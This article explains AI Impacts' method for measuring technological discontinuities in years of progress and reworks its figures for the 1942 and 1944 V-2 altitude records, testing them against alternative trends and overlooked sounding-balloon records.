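# The V-2 rocket and altitude records: AI Impacts' study of a jump in technological progress

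## How AI Impacts measures a technological jump in years

In October 1942 a German V-2 rocket rose higher than any previous human-made object, and in 1944 another V-2 went about twice as high. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) measures the 1942 record as a jump of 120 years of progress and the 1944 record as a jump of 11 years. These figures come from a larger project on how often technologies improve abruptly.

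AI Impacts is a small research group in Berkeley, California, that studies the future of artificial intelligence. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded it in 2014, and it is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. One of its questions was how much warning people would get of disruptive change as AI neared human level. Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, gave a practical reason for studying jumps first. Forecasters can extrapolate from how fast AI systems are improving, or watch how quickly automation replaces workers, but these indicators are much less informative if human-level AI arrives abruptly than if it arrives through the continuation of existing processes.

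The background to this is a dispute about AI takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. People disagree about how fast and how smooth it will be. Those who expect a jump point out that a new algorithm needs no factories, and that an AI able to do AI research could speed up its own improvement. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no argument of this kind strong enough to raise the odds of a jump above the low base rate for technologies in general, but treats the question as open. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that people often confuse a takeoff with a sudden break in it and a takeoff that is fast but continuous.

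AI Impacts studied past technologies to find how often they had jumped. According to its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), this gives researchers a starting estimate for AI, which they can adjust for whatever is special about AI. They can also check whether past jumps happened in the circumstances where the arguments about AI would lead them to expect jumps.

### Finding cases and records

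AI Impacts gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have changed abruptly. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which describes the group's procedure as of December 2019, traces them to questions on Facebook and Quora, personal communications, and image searches for graphs with a sharp step. Some came in response to a reward that AI Impacts (2015) offered in August 2015, of $50 to $500 for a good example, ideally one with more than twenty times the normal annual progress in under a year. Hsu (2015), in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, reported that the group had by then found two large jumps, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and that some of its funding came from Elon Musk. When the group wrote up its method, it had not started or not finished investigating about fifty of the suggestions.

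To measure a suggested jump such as the cotton gin, AI Impacts first has to choose a metric. It could use cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, or injuries to workers. The choice can determine whether a jump appears. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds a jump of about seven thousand years in explosive power per kilogram, but no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost roughly $10,400, while the same energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, excluding the cost of developing the bomb.

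In practice the researchers favoured metrics for which they could find data. They avoided metrics that someone could have constructed to contain a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's own street (the methodology page's example), and metrics very similar to one they already knew to jump. They also excluded a metric's first increase from zero. For example, the number of scooters of a particular brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which is infinitely many years of progress by this measure. AI Impacts treats these first increases as a separate phenomenon because every metric that starts at zero has one.

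For each date, the researchers recorded the best performance they were confident of. When a value or date was uncertain, they used the lowest plausible value and the latest plausible date, so they recorded a value between 10 and 12 as 10 and dated progress made at an unknown time between 2010 and 2015 to 2015. A low entry can make the next record look like a bigger jump than it was, so they might note the higher value where it mattered. They generally required at least two earlier points before a record could qualify as a jump, because with fewer there is no trend to compare it with.

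AI Impacts had no long series for the world's largest ships, so it used one for the British Royal Navy's ships of the line to bound the overall trend. Three years before the *Great Eastern*, a British passenger steamship launched in 1858, the largest ship in the world was only about 4% bigger than the navy's largest. The overall record therefore cannot have been growing much faster than the navy's. AI Impacts estimates that the *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of the navy's trend.

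### The calculation

The size of a jump is the time the earlier trend would have needed to make the same gain, less the time that actually passed:

> jump in years = (new record − last record) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

AI Impacts gives an example in arbitrary units. The last record, set five years ago, was 600, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. The new record is 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years, but it took 5, so the jump is 95 years. Equivalently, the old trend would have reached 610 by now and would have needed another 95 years to reach 800.

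The subtraction matters more than it may seem to. Suppose the same technology had stood still at 600 for a hundred years and then gone to 800 in a day. The gain is again worth 100 years, but 100 years have passed, and the jump is zero. Progress that is merely late does not count. People who had watched nothing happen for a century might well have found the new record astonishing, but it only brings the technology back to where the old trend would have put it. (The past rate runs up to the last record and no further, so the standstill does not drag it down.)

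Many technologies improve by a percentage each year, and for those the same calculation works on logarithms:

> jump in years = (ln new record − ln last record) ÷ past yearly growth in ln − years elapsed

If a metric grows from 100 to 400 in forty years, its natural logarithm rises by about 1.39, or 0.035 a year, which means the metric doubles every twenty years. If a new record of 6,400 is set ten years later, it is sixteen times the last record, a rise of about 2.77 in the logarithm. At the earlier rate, that rise would have taken eighty years. Subtracting the ten years that passed gives a jump of 70 years.

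Treating the same history as a straight line gives a different answer for the same technology. The metric rose by 300 units in forty years, or 7.5 a year. At that rate, a gain of 6,000 units would take 800 years, so the jump comes to 790 years.

The atomic bomb is a real example of how the choice of trend changes the number of years. Grace found that explosive power per unit of weight had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, then doubled more than eleven times when the first nuclear weapons appeared. At 550 years or more per doubling, eleven doublings are worth at least 6,000 years. A later calculation, which also assumes an exponential trend, gives about 7,000. Grace noted that a linear trend would have given a far more extreme number. The choice hardly affects the verdict on the bomb, because AI Impacts still gets more than 3,000 years from a linear trend, or from an exponential one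 that leaves out the early data point for gunpowder. It could matter a great deal for a jump near the 100-year threshold.

### Choosing the past trend

The past rate is the part of the formula that depends most on judgment. The researchers generally fitted either a straight line or an exponential to past progress, and did not look for curves that fitted better. They tended to call a trend linear if it did not bend upward, and leaned toward exponential if they could not tell. Exponential is the more cautious choice because, drawn through the same two points of a rising trend, an exponential climbs faster afterwards than a straight line does, so it always makes the next jump look smaller.

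Having only two shapes is a drawback for the ship data, because the navy's ships grew along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that heads for infinity at a finite date. Extrapolating the hyperbola makes the *Great Eastern* only 11 or 13 years early, while the usual exponential makes it about 400 years early. AI Impacts reports both results. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the ship appeared about 11 or 13 years before the date at which the hyperbola predicted ships of unlimited size, so its jump could not have been much bigger on that curve.

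The researchers also had to choose a period over which to measure the rate. They calculated the rate as the average between the period's first and last points, rather than by fitting a line to all of them. The points in between matter only for judging whether the whole period is one trend. The choice of starting date can change the rate greatly. AI Impacts gives the example of a trend that is basically flat from 1900 until 1967 and then becomes steep. A researcher assessing a record from 1992 may decide to measure the rate from 1967 and ignore the flat years.

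One surprising record did not much change the rate of progress that AI Impacts expected. After two in a row, the researchers usually accepted that progress had sped up, started a new trend, and judged the third record against it. As an invented example, suppose a metric stood at 10 in 1900 and 20 in 1967, and that every trend is linear.

| New record | Period used for the past rate | Past rate (units a year) | Jump |
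|---|---|---|---|
| 70 in 1977 | 1900 to 1967 | 0.15 | 325 years |
| 120 in 1987 | 1900 to 1977 | 0.78 | 54 years |
| 180 in 1992 | 1967 to 1987 | 5 | 7 years |

The 1992 record gains more in five years than either of the others gained in ten, but its jump is the only one too small to report. If the researcher had kept measuring from 1900, the jump would have been about 42 years. Changing the starting point is reasonable, since anyone who has just seen two leaps should be more prepared for another. However, this makes the size of a jump depend on how many surprises came just before it, and the V-2's two entries fall on either side of such a change.

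### Moderate, large and robust

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years at previous rates a moderate discontinuity, and a jump of at least 100 years a large one. It calls both "substantial". These labels reflect how far a record is from the researchers' best guess about the trend, regardless of how good that guess was. If the data are thin or scattered, a record can be a century away from the estimated trend without being very surprising.

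For that reason the project added a further test. A discontinuity is robust if a researcher judged it to be a clear departure from a well-established trend. There is no formula for this, and Grace describes the verdicts as her own judgment. She published them case by case in a spreadsheet so that readers could disagree. A noisy, short, sparse or inconsistent trend counts against a jump, and the more ambiguous the trend, the bigger the jump has to be to qualify as robust. The series for book production in Europe, for example, has one point every fifty or a hundred years, so a point a century ahead of the curve is not very surprising.

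A jump can also fail the robustness test because another came just before it. The Pyramid of Djoser raised the record for the tallest structure from about 13 metres to 62.5, and Grace judged that jump robust. Forty years later the Meidum Pyramid broke the record again, with a jump of more than a thousand years. She judged that one not robust, because it was unclear what trend to expect after Djoser. Only 20 of the project's 88 substantial discontinuities passed the test, and the V-2's 120-year jump was not one of them.

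Grace thought much of the data was at least somewhat unreliable, and she had corrected enough errors to assume that more remained. She would not have been surprised if the list of ten events with large, robust jumps changed by one or two entries, but she would have been surprised if it gained or lost more than three.

### What the selection of cases does to the frequencies

The researchers searched for jumps and for a time paid people to submit them, so the share of their trends that jumped is not representative of technologies at large. AI Impacts therefore offers its rates only as a "loose upper bound" for similar trends. The selection pushes the rates up, but the group studied some trends over only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest. The count also depends on how finely one divides the metrics, because a single event can produce a jump in several related trends,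 and one can define any number of them. For this reason, Grace puts more weight on the number of distinct events.

Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Katja Grace*, quotes Grace as saying that big jumps are "fairly rare, so that should not be the default expectation". By 2020, as the collection grew, she had come to think them more common, though still not that common. She had read too much into the difficulty of finding good examples, and better suggestions arrived later. More systematic calculations had also turned up many jumps that do not look remarkable to the naked eye, which she calls non-robust. The V-2 flight of 1942 is one of these, and she left it unclear how much they matter.

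## The altitude record and the V-2's two entries

Katja Grace and Rick Korzekwa studied altitude records for AI Impacts after Stephen Jordan and others suggested that the records might contain a jump. They looked for the greatest height that any object, whatever its purpose, had reached by means of human technology, measured from the ground at the launch site. This definition excludes mountaineering, objects tied to birds, debris picked up by hurricanes, and early attempts at flight in which someone jumped off a tower and came down slowly. An Ottoman flyer, Hezârfen Ahmed Çelebi, reportedly covered more than 3 km that way while losing 77 metres of height.

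Stones thrown by hand and debris from accidental gunpowder explosions both count. Including accidents affects where the record starts, because the highest object the researchers know of before the late 1700s is debris from a gunpowder building that blew up in 1280. They estimate that the debris rose about 2.5 km. Kites may have gone nearly as high, since people had silk and kites long before that and modern kites often fly at 2 km.

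A later companion study, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022), covers only heights that people reached, measured from sea level. It finds only one jump of more than ten years since 1800, a 23-year jump from Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight. The V-2 has no entry because it carried nobody.

Unlike most of the project's other metrics, altitude never jumps on a fine enough timescale, because a rising object passes through every height below its peak. To get round this, AI Impacts considered crediting the whole peak height to the date of the innovation behind it, but chose instead to measure how much progress happened within a short period. The researchers record a flight of less than about a day at its peak height on the date given, and for longer journeys they estimate a height roughly once a year. They call this "ad hoc", but it makes no difference to the V-2, whose flights lasted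 minutes.

AI Impacts' pages give different dates for the study. The copy on the group's wiki is dated 9 February 2018. The page on its original site is dated 7 February 2020, and the group's index, *Historical Continuity of Progress*, matches that date. Both copies cite encyclopedia articles in versions from August to November 2019, so AI Impacts cannot have published this text in 2018. The 2020 date is more reliable, although an earlier draft may have existed.

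### Six jumps since 1783

The search for jumps begins in 1783, when balloons produced a run of records close together. AI Impacts finds six jumps of more than ten years:

| Year | Object | Height | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1784 | Balloon | 4 km | 1,032 years |
| 1803 | Balloon | 7.28 km | 1,693 years |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | 42.3 km | 227 years |
| 1942 | V-2 rocket | 85 km | 120 years |
| 1944 | V-2 rocket | 174.6 km | 11 years |
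| 1957 | Pellets, after one day | 864,000 km | 35 years |

The balloon jumps are so large because the altitude record had barely risen before them. In December 1783 a hydrogen balloon reached 2.7 km, barely higher than the debris of 1280. The next year's balloon added 1,300 metres. Counting that gain as 1,032 years of progress implies an earlier trend of only about 1.3 metres a year, a rate for which the researchers had very little evidence. They point out that the jump would still be large if the true rate were ten times higher. This is correct, but only just, since the jump would then be about 103 years.

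AI Impacts did not search thoroughly for flights in the two decades before the 1803 record. Even if the gain had built up evenly over those years, each year would still have contained about 85 years of extra progress.

The 1957 entry comes from an experiment by Fritz Zwicky. That October, a rocket carried up shaped charges, explosives that concentrate their force in one direction, which shot out centimetre-sized pellets. At least one pellet apparently went into orbit around the Sun. AI Impacts found no earlier human-made object that had escaped the Earth. Nobody tracked the pellets, but AI Impacts estimates that they were still moving at about 10 km a second as they left the Earth's gravity. At that speed they would travel 864,000 km in a day, more than six hundred times the previous record.

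A gain of that size equals only 35 years of progress because rockets had been raising the record so quickly since the war. If the trend was exponential, the 35-year figure implies that the record was already doubling about every four years. Counting the pellets' whole eventual distance as a single jump would raise the figure to 66 years.

### A missile built for range

The three entries from 1918 to 1944 are all German weapons. Germany used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from about 120 km away in the last year of the First World War. Each shell weighed 106 kg but held only 7 kg of explosive, and the gun was accurate enough to hit a city but not much smaller targets. Grace repeats the usual explanation that the Germans wanted to break Parisian morale. If so, a gun that could fire this high may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. She suggests more broadly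 that the altitude record may have followed changing demand for other things more than it followed technical progress.

The V-2 fits that suggestion well. The Treaty of Versailles banned the Paris Gun, and in the 1930s the German army became interested in rockets as a replacement. It wanted to deliver explosives over a long distance, and altitude was a by-product. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the resulting missile carried a 2,200-pound (1,000 kg) warhead over 200 miles (320 km). That is more than nine times the weight of a Paris Gun shell, carried about two and a half times as far. The high command hoped the missile would terrify the British. Meanwhile, the arms maker Krupp kept developing long-range guns, but the model it delivered in 1939 had about the same range as the Paris Gun.

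The flight behind the 1942 entry took place on 3 October at Peenemünde, the army's research station on the Baltic coast. It was the fourth test and the first success. RussianSpaceWeb, a history of rocketry, gives the height as 85 km, the figure AI Impacts uses. Other accounts give 85 to 90 km, and Astronomy's *Oct. 3, 1942* (2026) gives 60 miles (97 km).

The 1944 entry is for the missile with serial number MW 18014. According to Astronomy, von Braun's team launched it on 20 June from Greifswalder Oie, a tiny island off Peenemünde, during a series of vertical tests. The launch tested how the missile behaved in a near vacuum. AI Impacts gives its peak altitude as 174.6 km, while other histories give 176 km. A later missile in the same series reached about 189 km, but nobody recorded the date.

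AI Impacts used an online encyclopedia's list of V-2 test launches rather than the original flight records. It inferred from that list that three of the flights had set altitude records. The last, in 1946, was too small an advance to appear in the table.

They also reasoned that the 1942 missile must have been the highest object of its time because people regard the V-2 as the first object to reach space. This argument is odd because the usual boundary of space is now 100 km, which the 1942 flight did not reach. In *The Edge of Space*, the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell (2018) argues that the boundary should be 80 km, partly because satellites on elongated orbits can survive brief dips to between 80 and 90 km. By that definition, the 1942 missile did reach space.

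The boundary makes no difference to the size of the jump, but another part of McDowell's argument does support the record. He finds that craft which need air to hold them up have a ceiling near 50 km, and the best balloon he lists reached 53 km in 2002. No forgotten balloon can have been higher than the V-2 in 1942. (Forgotten balloons could still affect the earlier trend.)

### From range to height

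Since the army specified its weapons by range, it is useful to know how high a given range takes a missile. For an object that coasts over flat ground without air resistance, the relation is simple:

> peak height = range × tan(launch angle) ÷ 4

An object travels farthest when launched at 45 degrees, where the tangent is 1, so its peak height is a quarter of its range. Launched straight up at the same speed, it rises to half that range. A missile with a range of 320 km should therefore peak at about 80 km on its way to a target and at about 160 km when fired straight up. These heights are close to the V-2's two records. The formula is crude, since a V-2 burned its engine for about a minute and was well above the ground when it began to coast, but it mostly explains the records.

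The formula also gives a rough check on the Paris Gun's height. The gun fired at 55 degrees to a range of 130 km, which implies a height of 46 km, close to the recorded 42.3 km. The German army seems to have destroyed the guns, and for a long time outsiders did not know their exact capabilities. Grace did not think this mattered much for the record, because people had seen where the gun stood and where the shells fell, and height is closely related to range.

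In the 1942 flight, a fault in the program that tilted the missile over after launch kept it too steep, and it came down only 190 km away. A height of 85 km and a range of 190 km imply an effective angle of about 61 degrees. The fault therefore contributed to the first of the V-2's two records.

The second entry, the 1944 record, came from firing the existing V-2 design straight up after its performance had improved. At the speed it reached, the October 1942 missile would have climbed only about 110 km if fired vertically. The Peenemünde team did launch a V-2 vertically a month later, and it reached 67 km. By 1944 the missiles were performing much better. One that crashed in Sweden on 13 June of that year had travelled about 350 km. Half that distance, 175 km, is almost exactly the height that MW 18014 reached a week later.

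The direction of fire also complicates the comparison with guns. The 1918 record of 42.3 km is the height a Paris Gun shell reached on its way to a target, while the 1944 record comes from a V-2 fired vertically as a test. For small weapons, AI Impacts often used the height a shot could reach if fired straight up, whether or not anyone had done so. For rare, fixed weapons such as the Paris Gun, it assumed that nobody ever had. The Paris Gun's shells left the barrel at 1,640 metres a second, enough to carry a vertical shot to about 137 km without air resistance. With drag, a vertical shot would have stopped well short of that but still gone higher than 42.3 km.

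### Rebuilding the 120 and the 11 years

AI Impacts keeps its calculations in a spreadsheet. The two calculations below are reconstructions from the published heights and dates, and they may differ from the spreadsheet in some details.

The 120 years follow from a straight line between the hydrogen balloon of December 1783 and the Paris Gun of March 1918:

> past rate = (42,300 − 2,700) ÷ 134.3 years ≈ 295 metres a year
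>
> jump = (85,000 − 42,300) ÷ 295 − 24.5 ≈ 145 − 24.5 ≈ 120 years

The V-2 added 42.7 km, which was slightly more than the whole gain between 1783 and 1918.

The 11-year figure is harder to reproduce. On the straight line above, the 1944 flight would have been about 300 years early, so the researchers must have switched to a steeper trend, as their method allows after surprises. An exponential fits if it starts from the record before the Paris Gun's, which belonged to a 1914 German naval gun nicknamed "Max".

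The study's text does not give a height for Max, but the size of the Paris Gun's jump implies one. If the researchers measured that jump of 227 years against a straight line from December 1783 to 1914, Max must have reached about 17 km. The line then rises by 110 metres a year, so the Paris Gun's extra 25.3 km equal about 230 years of progress, from which the researchers would subtract the roughly four years that had passed. Seventeen kilometres is between ten and eleven miles, but Grace puts the earlier German record at "around 1 mile". That must be a slip, since balloons had already gone more than twice as high in 1784.

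With Max at 17 km in 1914 and the V-2 at 85 km in October 1942, the record had grown fivefold in about 28.5 years:

> past growth = ln(85 ÷ 17) ÷ 28.5 ≈ 0.0565 a year
>
> jump = ln(174.6 ÷ 85) ÷ 0.0565 − 1.7 ≈ 12.7 − 1.7 = 11 years

On this trend the record doubles about every twelve years. The 1944 flight slightly more than doubled it in 1.7 years, so it was 11 years early. The 17 km height that was fitted to the 227 years also gives these 11 years without further adjustment, which is some evidence for the reconstruction. The match to the 227 years is not evidence, because the height was chosen to produce it.

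The 1944 V-2 flight raised the altitude record by 89.6 km in less than two years, more than twice the gain of the 1942 flight, but the study counts it as less than a tenth as many years of progress at the previous rate. Most of the difference arises because the study uses a different trend for each flight. It compares the 1942 flight with a slow linear trend that began with balloons, and the 1944 flight with a curve that began in 1914 and already included the Paris Gun and the first V-2 record.

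The doubt about the 1942 height also affects the two results differently. If the missile reached 90 km instead of 85, the first jump grows from 120 years to about 137, and at 97 km it would be about 160, so it is a large discontinuity in every case. The second jump shrinks as the first grows, because the later flight is then compared with a higher record and a steeper trend. At 90 km it falls to between nine and ten years, just below the threshold for a moderate discontinuity, and at 97 km to about eight. The V-2's second entry is in the table partly because AI Impacts used 85 km, the lowest of these figures, for the first entry.

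### Absent from the robust lists

In April 2020 Grace published two lists of the jumps she judged robust. The Paris Gun is among the ten events on the list for jumps of a century or more, and the 1957 pellets are among the five on the list for jumps of ten to a hundred years. Neither list includes the V-2 or the balloons.

The 1942 flight cannot have been left off the list because its jump was too small, since the jump passes the 100-year threshold and is more than three times the pellets' 35 years. Grace explains several of the events on her lists but does not discuss the V-2, so the reason has to be inferred. The most likely reason is that after the Paris Gun there was no clear trend for the V-2 to depart from. The gun raised the record in 1918 to about two and a half times its previous height, only four years after Max, and the record then did not change for 24 years. Someone in 1942 could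 reasonably have expected either slow progress along the older trend or fast progress like the jump to the Paris Gun, and the V-2 came a century early only if slow progress was expected. Grace gave a similar reason for rejecting the second of the two early pyramids.

Because of this verdict, AI Impacts includes the 1942 flight in its count of 39 large discontinuities but not in its count of 14 that are both large and robust. The V-2 therefore does not support the project's headline finding of ten events.

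A record for all objects can suddenly start rising faster when one type of object, improving steadily from far below, overtakes the rest. Grace also thought this might have happened with rockets and altitude. If so, someone who followed rockets alone could have seen their record rising for some time before it became the record for all objects.

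## Whether the V-2 jump survives other trends and fuller data

AI Impacts' 120-year figure for the V-2 comes from a straight line between a balloon flight in 1783 and the Paris Gun in 1918. Another researcher could reasonably have drawn a different trend through the same records, which also have gaps. The alternative figures below are approximate. They come from putting other published heights, dates and trends into AI Impacts' formula, and are not its own estimates.

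### The shape of the trend

The smallest change is to keep both end points and join them with an exponential curve instead of a line:

> past growth = ln(42,300 ÷ 2,700) ÷ 134.3 ≈ 0.0205 a year
>
> jump = ln(85,000 ÷ 42,300) ÷ 0.0205 − 24.5 ≈ 34 − 24.5 = 9.5 years

On this curve the record doubles about every 34 years. The V-2 slightly more than doubled it after 24.5 years, so it came 9.5 years early. That is just below the ten-year threshold, and the 1942 flight would no longer appear in the table.

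The V-2 falls short by so little that the result depends on the flight's height, which is uncertain. If the missile reached 90 km instead of 85, it was 12 years ahead of the trend, and at 97 km it was 16 years ahead. Under an exponential trend, the V-2 is therefore either a discontinuity at the low end of the moderate range or not one at all. No published height comes close to making it a large one.

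AI Impacts chose between a linear and an exponential trend for each record "depending on what fits well at that time". Neither fits the years from 1783 to 1918 well, but the exponential is closer. The altitude record was about 9 km in 1862 and about 15 km in 1893. The linear trend gives 26 km and 35 km for those years, and the exponential gives about 14 km and 25 km. AI Impacts also usually called a trend linear only if it did not curve upward, and this one did.

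In AI Impacts' data, though, most of the bend comes from the Paris Gun. The earlier records, from 4 km in 1784 to about 17 km for the naval gun "Max" in 1914, lie fairly close to a straight line. AI Impacts may have chosen a linear trend for those years and kept it after the gun, since it did not usually start a new trend after a single surprise. This would be consistent with its method, but it gives the V-2 an odd trend line, which is straight because of the records before 1918 but gets more than half of its slope from the gun.

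### The starting point

The trend could also start in 1893, when French sounding balloons, which carried weather instruments but no crew, reached about 15.24 km. A straight line from there to the Paris Gun climbs by about 1,080 metres a year, nearly four times as fast as the line from 1783. At that rate, the V-2's extra 42.7 km would have taken about 39.5 years, so the V-2 was 15 years early.

| First record in the trend | V-2 on a straight line | V-2 on an exponential |
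|---|---|---|
| 2.7 km in 1783 | 120 years early | 9.5 years early |
| 7.28 km in 1803 | 115 years early | 21 years early |
| 15.24 km in 1893 | 15 years early | 7 years late |

Starting the exponential trend in 1803 makes the V-2's jump look larger, because it leaves out the first twenty years of ballooning, when the record nearly tripled. If the trend starts in 1893 instead, the V-2 came later than the trend predicts.

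The case for starting the trend in 1893 looks weak on AI Impacts' own data. That data appears to include the 1893 balloons, but only Max and the Paris Gun between them and the V-2, and the Paris Gun was a surprise. Few people would discard a century of balloon records for a trend of three points. Adding the records that AI Impacts missed makes the case much stronger.

### Balloons missing from the study

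AI Impacts took its balloon records from an online list, which it noted might not cover all uncrewed balloons. Still, it thought its data for 1803 to 1942 was "relatively complete", except perhaps for some less important military projectiles. It could not think of any other type of object that might have gone higher than aircraft, balloons and shells.

Sounding balloons had gone much higher than anything the study includes from before the Paris Gun. *Twenty-Three Miles High*, a 1914 article in New Zealand's King Country Chronicle, describes them as usually about six feet across and filled with hydrogen. A balloon rose until the thin air made it burst or collapse, and a parachute brought the instruments down. Because it carried no crew, it could be small and could reach heights that would have killed people.

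The 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* reports that a balloon from Uccle, Belgium, reached 25,989 metres in 1907. According to the King Country Chronicle, a US Weather Bureau balloon reached 30,400 metres at Huron, South Dakota, on 1 September 1910. The bureau's own readings, reproduced in *Meteorological measurements in the upper air at station Huron* (Moore 2014), go up to 30,486 metres above sea level. The station stood at 392 metres, so the balloon rose about 30.1 km above its launch site.

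The highest flight came from Pavia, in northern Italy, and its date is less certain. *Explorers of the Air*, in the Kaipara and Waitemata Echo, reported in April 1914 that a balloon had "lately" reached 121,000 feet (36.9 km). In September the King Country Chronicle gave 37,000 metres. Puig (1932), in *A proposit de les ascensions a l'estratosfera del professor Piccard*, dates the flight to 1912 and gives 37,700 metres, though he places the meteorologist responsible, a Professor Gamba, in Padua. According to Puig, no sounding balloon had gone higher since. Not everyone seems to have accepted a height this great. A 1931 work by Charles Talman, included in a book list at the Radiosonde Museum, puts the greatest height of a sounding balloon at 22 miles (about 35 km).

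The balloon heights also call for caution because meteorologists calculated them from air pressure readings. *The Aviator and the Weather Bureau* (Carpenter, 1916) describes a balloon over southern California that recorded 23 millimetres of mercury at 23,870 metres, compared with about 760 at sea level. Pressure at such heights halves roughly every five kilometres, so it would have been only three or four millimetres at 37 km. An error of one millimetre in the barometer reading would have put the calculated height off by about two kilometres.

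Anyone who distrusts the Italian flight can use the American record instead. Carpenter, who attended the soundings at Avalon, California, gives a height of 32,643 metres for 30 July 1913.

### What the balloons do to the Paris Gun

The missing balloons greatly reduce the Paris Gun's jump of 227 years. Taking the Uccle flight of 1907 as the previous record, and dating it to the middle of the year:

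> past rate = (25,989 − 2,700) ÷ 123.6 years ≈ 188 metres a year
>
> jump = (42,300 − 25,989) ÷ 188 − 10.7 ≈ 87 − 11 = 76 years

Including the balloon shrinks the jump because it leaves less height for the gun to add and makes the earlier trend steeper. Including the higher balloons shrinks it further.

| Record before the Paris Gun | Height | Gun's jump on a straight line | Gun's jump on an exponential |
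|---|---|---|---|
| Max, 1914 (AI Impacts' data) | about 17 km | 227 years | 61 years |
| Uccle, 1907 | 26.0 km | 76 years | 16 years |
| Huron, 1910 | 30.1 km | 49 years | 10 years |
| Avalon, 1913 | 32.6 km | 37 years | 9 years |
| Pavia, 1912 | 37.0 km | 14 years | 1 year |

The doubts about the Pavia flight hardly matter. The gun was 17 years ahead of a straight-line trend using the lowest height and latest date the sources give for the flight, and 11 years ahead using the greatest height and earliest date. The Avalon flight alone brings the gun's lead well below 100 years.

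AI Impacts had accepted that gradual progress between 1893 and 1918 might have made the Paris Gun unremarkable, but thought it "fairly unlikely" that its researchers would have missed all such progress. It also thought the gun was very probably at least a moderate discontinuity. Against a linear trend, the gun still is one, but it no longer belongs on Grace's list of ten events with large, robust jumps, in which she had expected an error or two.

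Balloon flights account for part of the jump otherwise attributed to the V-2. Measured against the 1893 record, the Uccle flight was itself about 80 years ahead of the trend line from 1783. Other soundings probably filled part of that gap. Puig mentions balloons that Prince Albert of Monaco sent up over the Atlantic, some of which reached 20 km, but gives no dates for them.

For about a decade before the Paris Gun, Belgian, American and Italian meteorologists held the altitude record with balloons. This contradicts AI Impacts' conclusion that every altitude record between the balloons of the 1800s and the space rockets of the 1950s seemed to be a German military effort.

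### Why the 120 years stay the same

None of these balloons changes the V-2's 120-year jump, because the past rate of progress depends only on the trend's two end points, which are still the balloon of 1783 and the gun of 1918.

A missing record could change the figure directly only if it had beaten the Paris Gun's 42.3 km before October 1942. Balloons came close. Poverty Bay Herald's *Altitude of 25 Miles* (1935) reported a Soviet claim of 129,855 feet (39.6 km) for an uncrewed balloon with a radio transmitter. Wonders of World Aviation's *Sounding the Skyways* gives 125,505 feet (38.3 km) as the best for a pilot balloon, a small balloon that observers track from the ground to measure the wind.

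The balloons matter to the V-2 indirectly, because they make 1893 a much more natural start for the trend. With the highest balloons included, the record goes from 15.2 km in 1893 to 26 km in 1907, 30 km in 1910, 37 km in 1912 and 42.3 km in 1918. It rises fairly steadily, by about 1.1 km a year, which is far faster than at any time in the previous ninety years. AI Impacts gives the example of a trend that is flat until 1967 and then steep, which suggests starting where the steep part begins. On a straight line starting in 1893, the Paris Gun was about a year late and the V-2 was 15 years early.

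Fifteen years is a better estimate than 120 because it uses a trend that the records followed. Its weakness is that the climb had almost stopped by 1942. If the Italian and Soviet heights are right, uncrewed balloons gained less than 3 km between 1912 and 1935. Anyone who expected the record to keep rising by a kilometre a year would have had to expect something other than a balloon to raise it.

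### Firing both weapons straight up

The way the study measured guns could have shifted the figure in the opposite direction. The study used only the height the Paris Gun's shells reached on the way to Paris. A fairer comparison would use the height that the gun's shells and the V-2 could each reach if fired straight up.

That is roughly 65 km for the gun, at half its range, and about 110 km for the October 1942 missile. On a straight line from 1783:

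> past rate = (65,000 − 2,700) ÷ 134.3 years ≈ 464 metres a year
>
> jump = (110,000 − 65,000) ÷ 464 − 24.5 ≈ 97 − 24.5 ≈ 72 years

So equal treatment makes the jump smaller. The jump grows only if one credits the 1942 V-2 design with the heights that later missiles reached. One of them reached about 189 km, which would make the jump worth around 240 years of progress at the previous rate. But crediting the October 1942 flight with that height would count two more years of work as part of the first success.

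### Rockets on their own

Grace suggested that rockets might have been improving steadily from far below until they overtook everything else. The American engineer Robert Goddard's flights allow a rough test. His first liquid-fuel rocket rose about 12 metres in March 1926, and his best flight, in March 1937, is usually put at 2.4 to 2.7 km, so the height doubled about every year and a half. At that rate, rockets would have reached between 30 and 45 km by October 1942, so by this trend the V-2 was only about two years early.

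This supports Grace, but the growth rate is high largely because the first rocket barely left the ground, and almost any technology appears to grow fast when measured from such a low start. If the trend starts instead from Goddard's flight of December 1930, which reached about 600 metres, the doubling time is about three years and the V-2 was roughly ten years early. With either starting point, the jump is far smaller than 120 years. Probably no one could have used such a trend at the time, since Goddard published little and the German army developed its rockets in secret.

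### The record for people

Rocket aircraft took the altitude record for people from balloons without a jump. A balloon set the record at about 22 km in 1935, and nobody broke it for sixteen years. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts study of this record, guesses that the Second World War drew research effort away to more pressing work. An American rocket aircraft broke the record only slightly in 1951, reaching about 24 km, and later flights raised it to nearly 52 km by March 1961. Two weeks later, Yuri Gagarin reached 327 km.

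Heninger measures Gagarin's flight as a jump of 23 years, and the published heights reproduce this on an exponential trend:

> past growth = ln(51.7 ÷ 24.2) ÷ 9.6 years ≈ 0.079 a year
>
> jump = ln(327 ÷ 51.7) ÷ 0.079 ≈ 23 years

A straight line through the same two rocket aircraft records would put Gagarin's flight about 96 years ahead of trend. The V-2's 120-year jump is measured against a linear trend and Gagarin's 23-year jump against an exponential one, so the two figures are not comparable. When both are measured against exponential trends, Gagarin's jump is more than twice the V-2's, which is 9.5 years.

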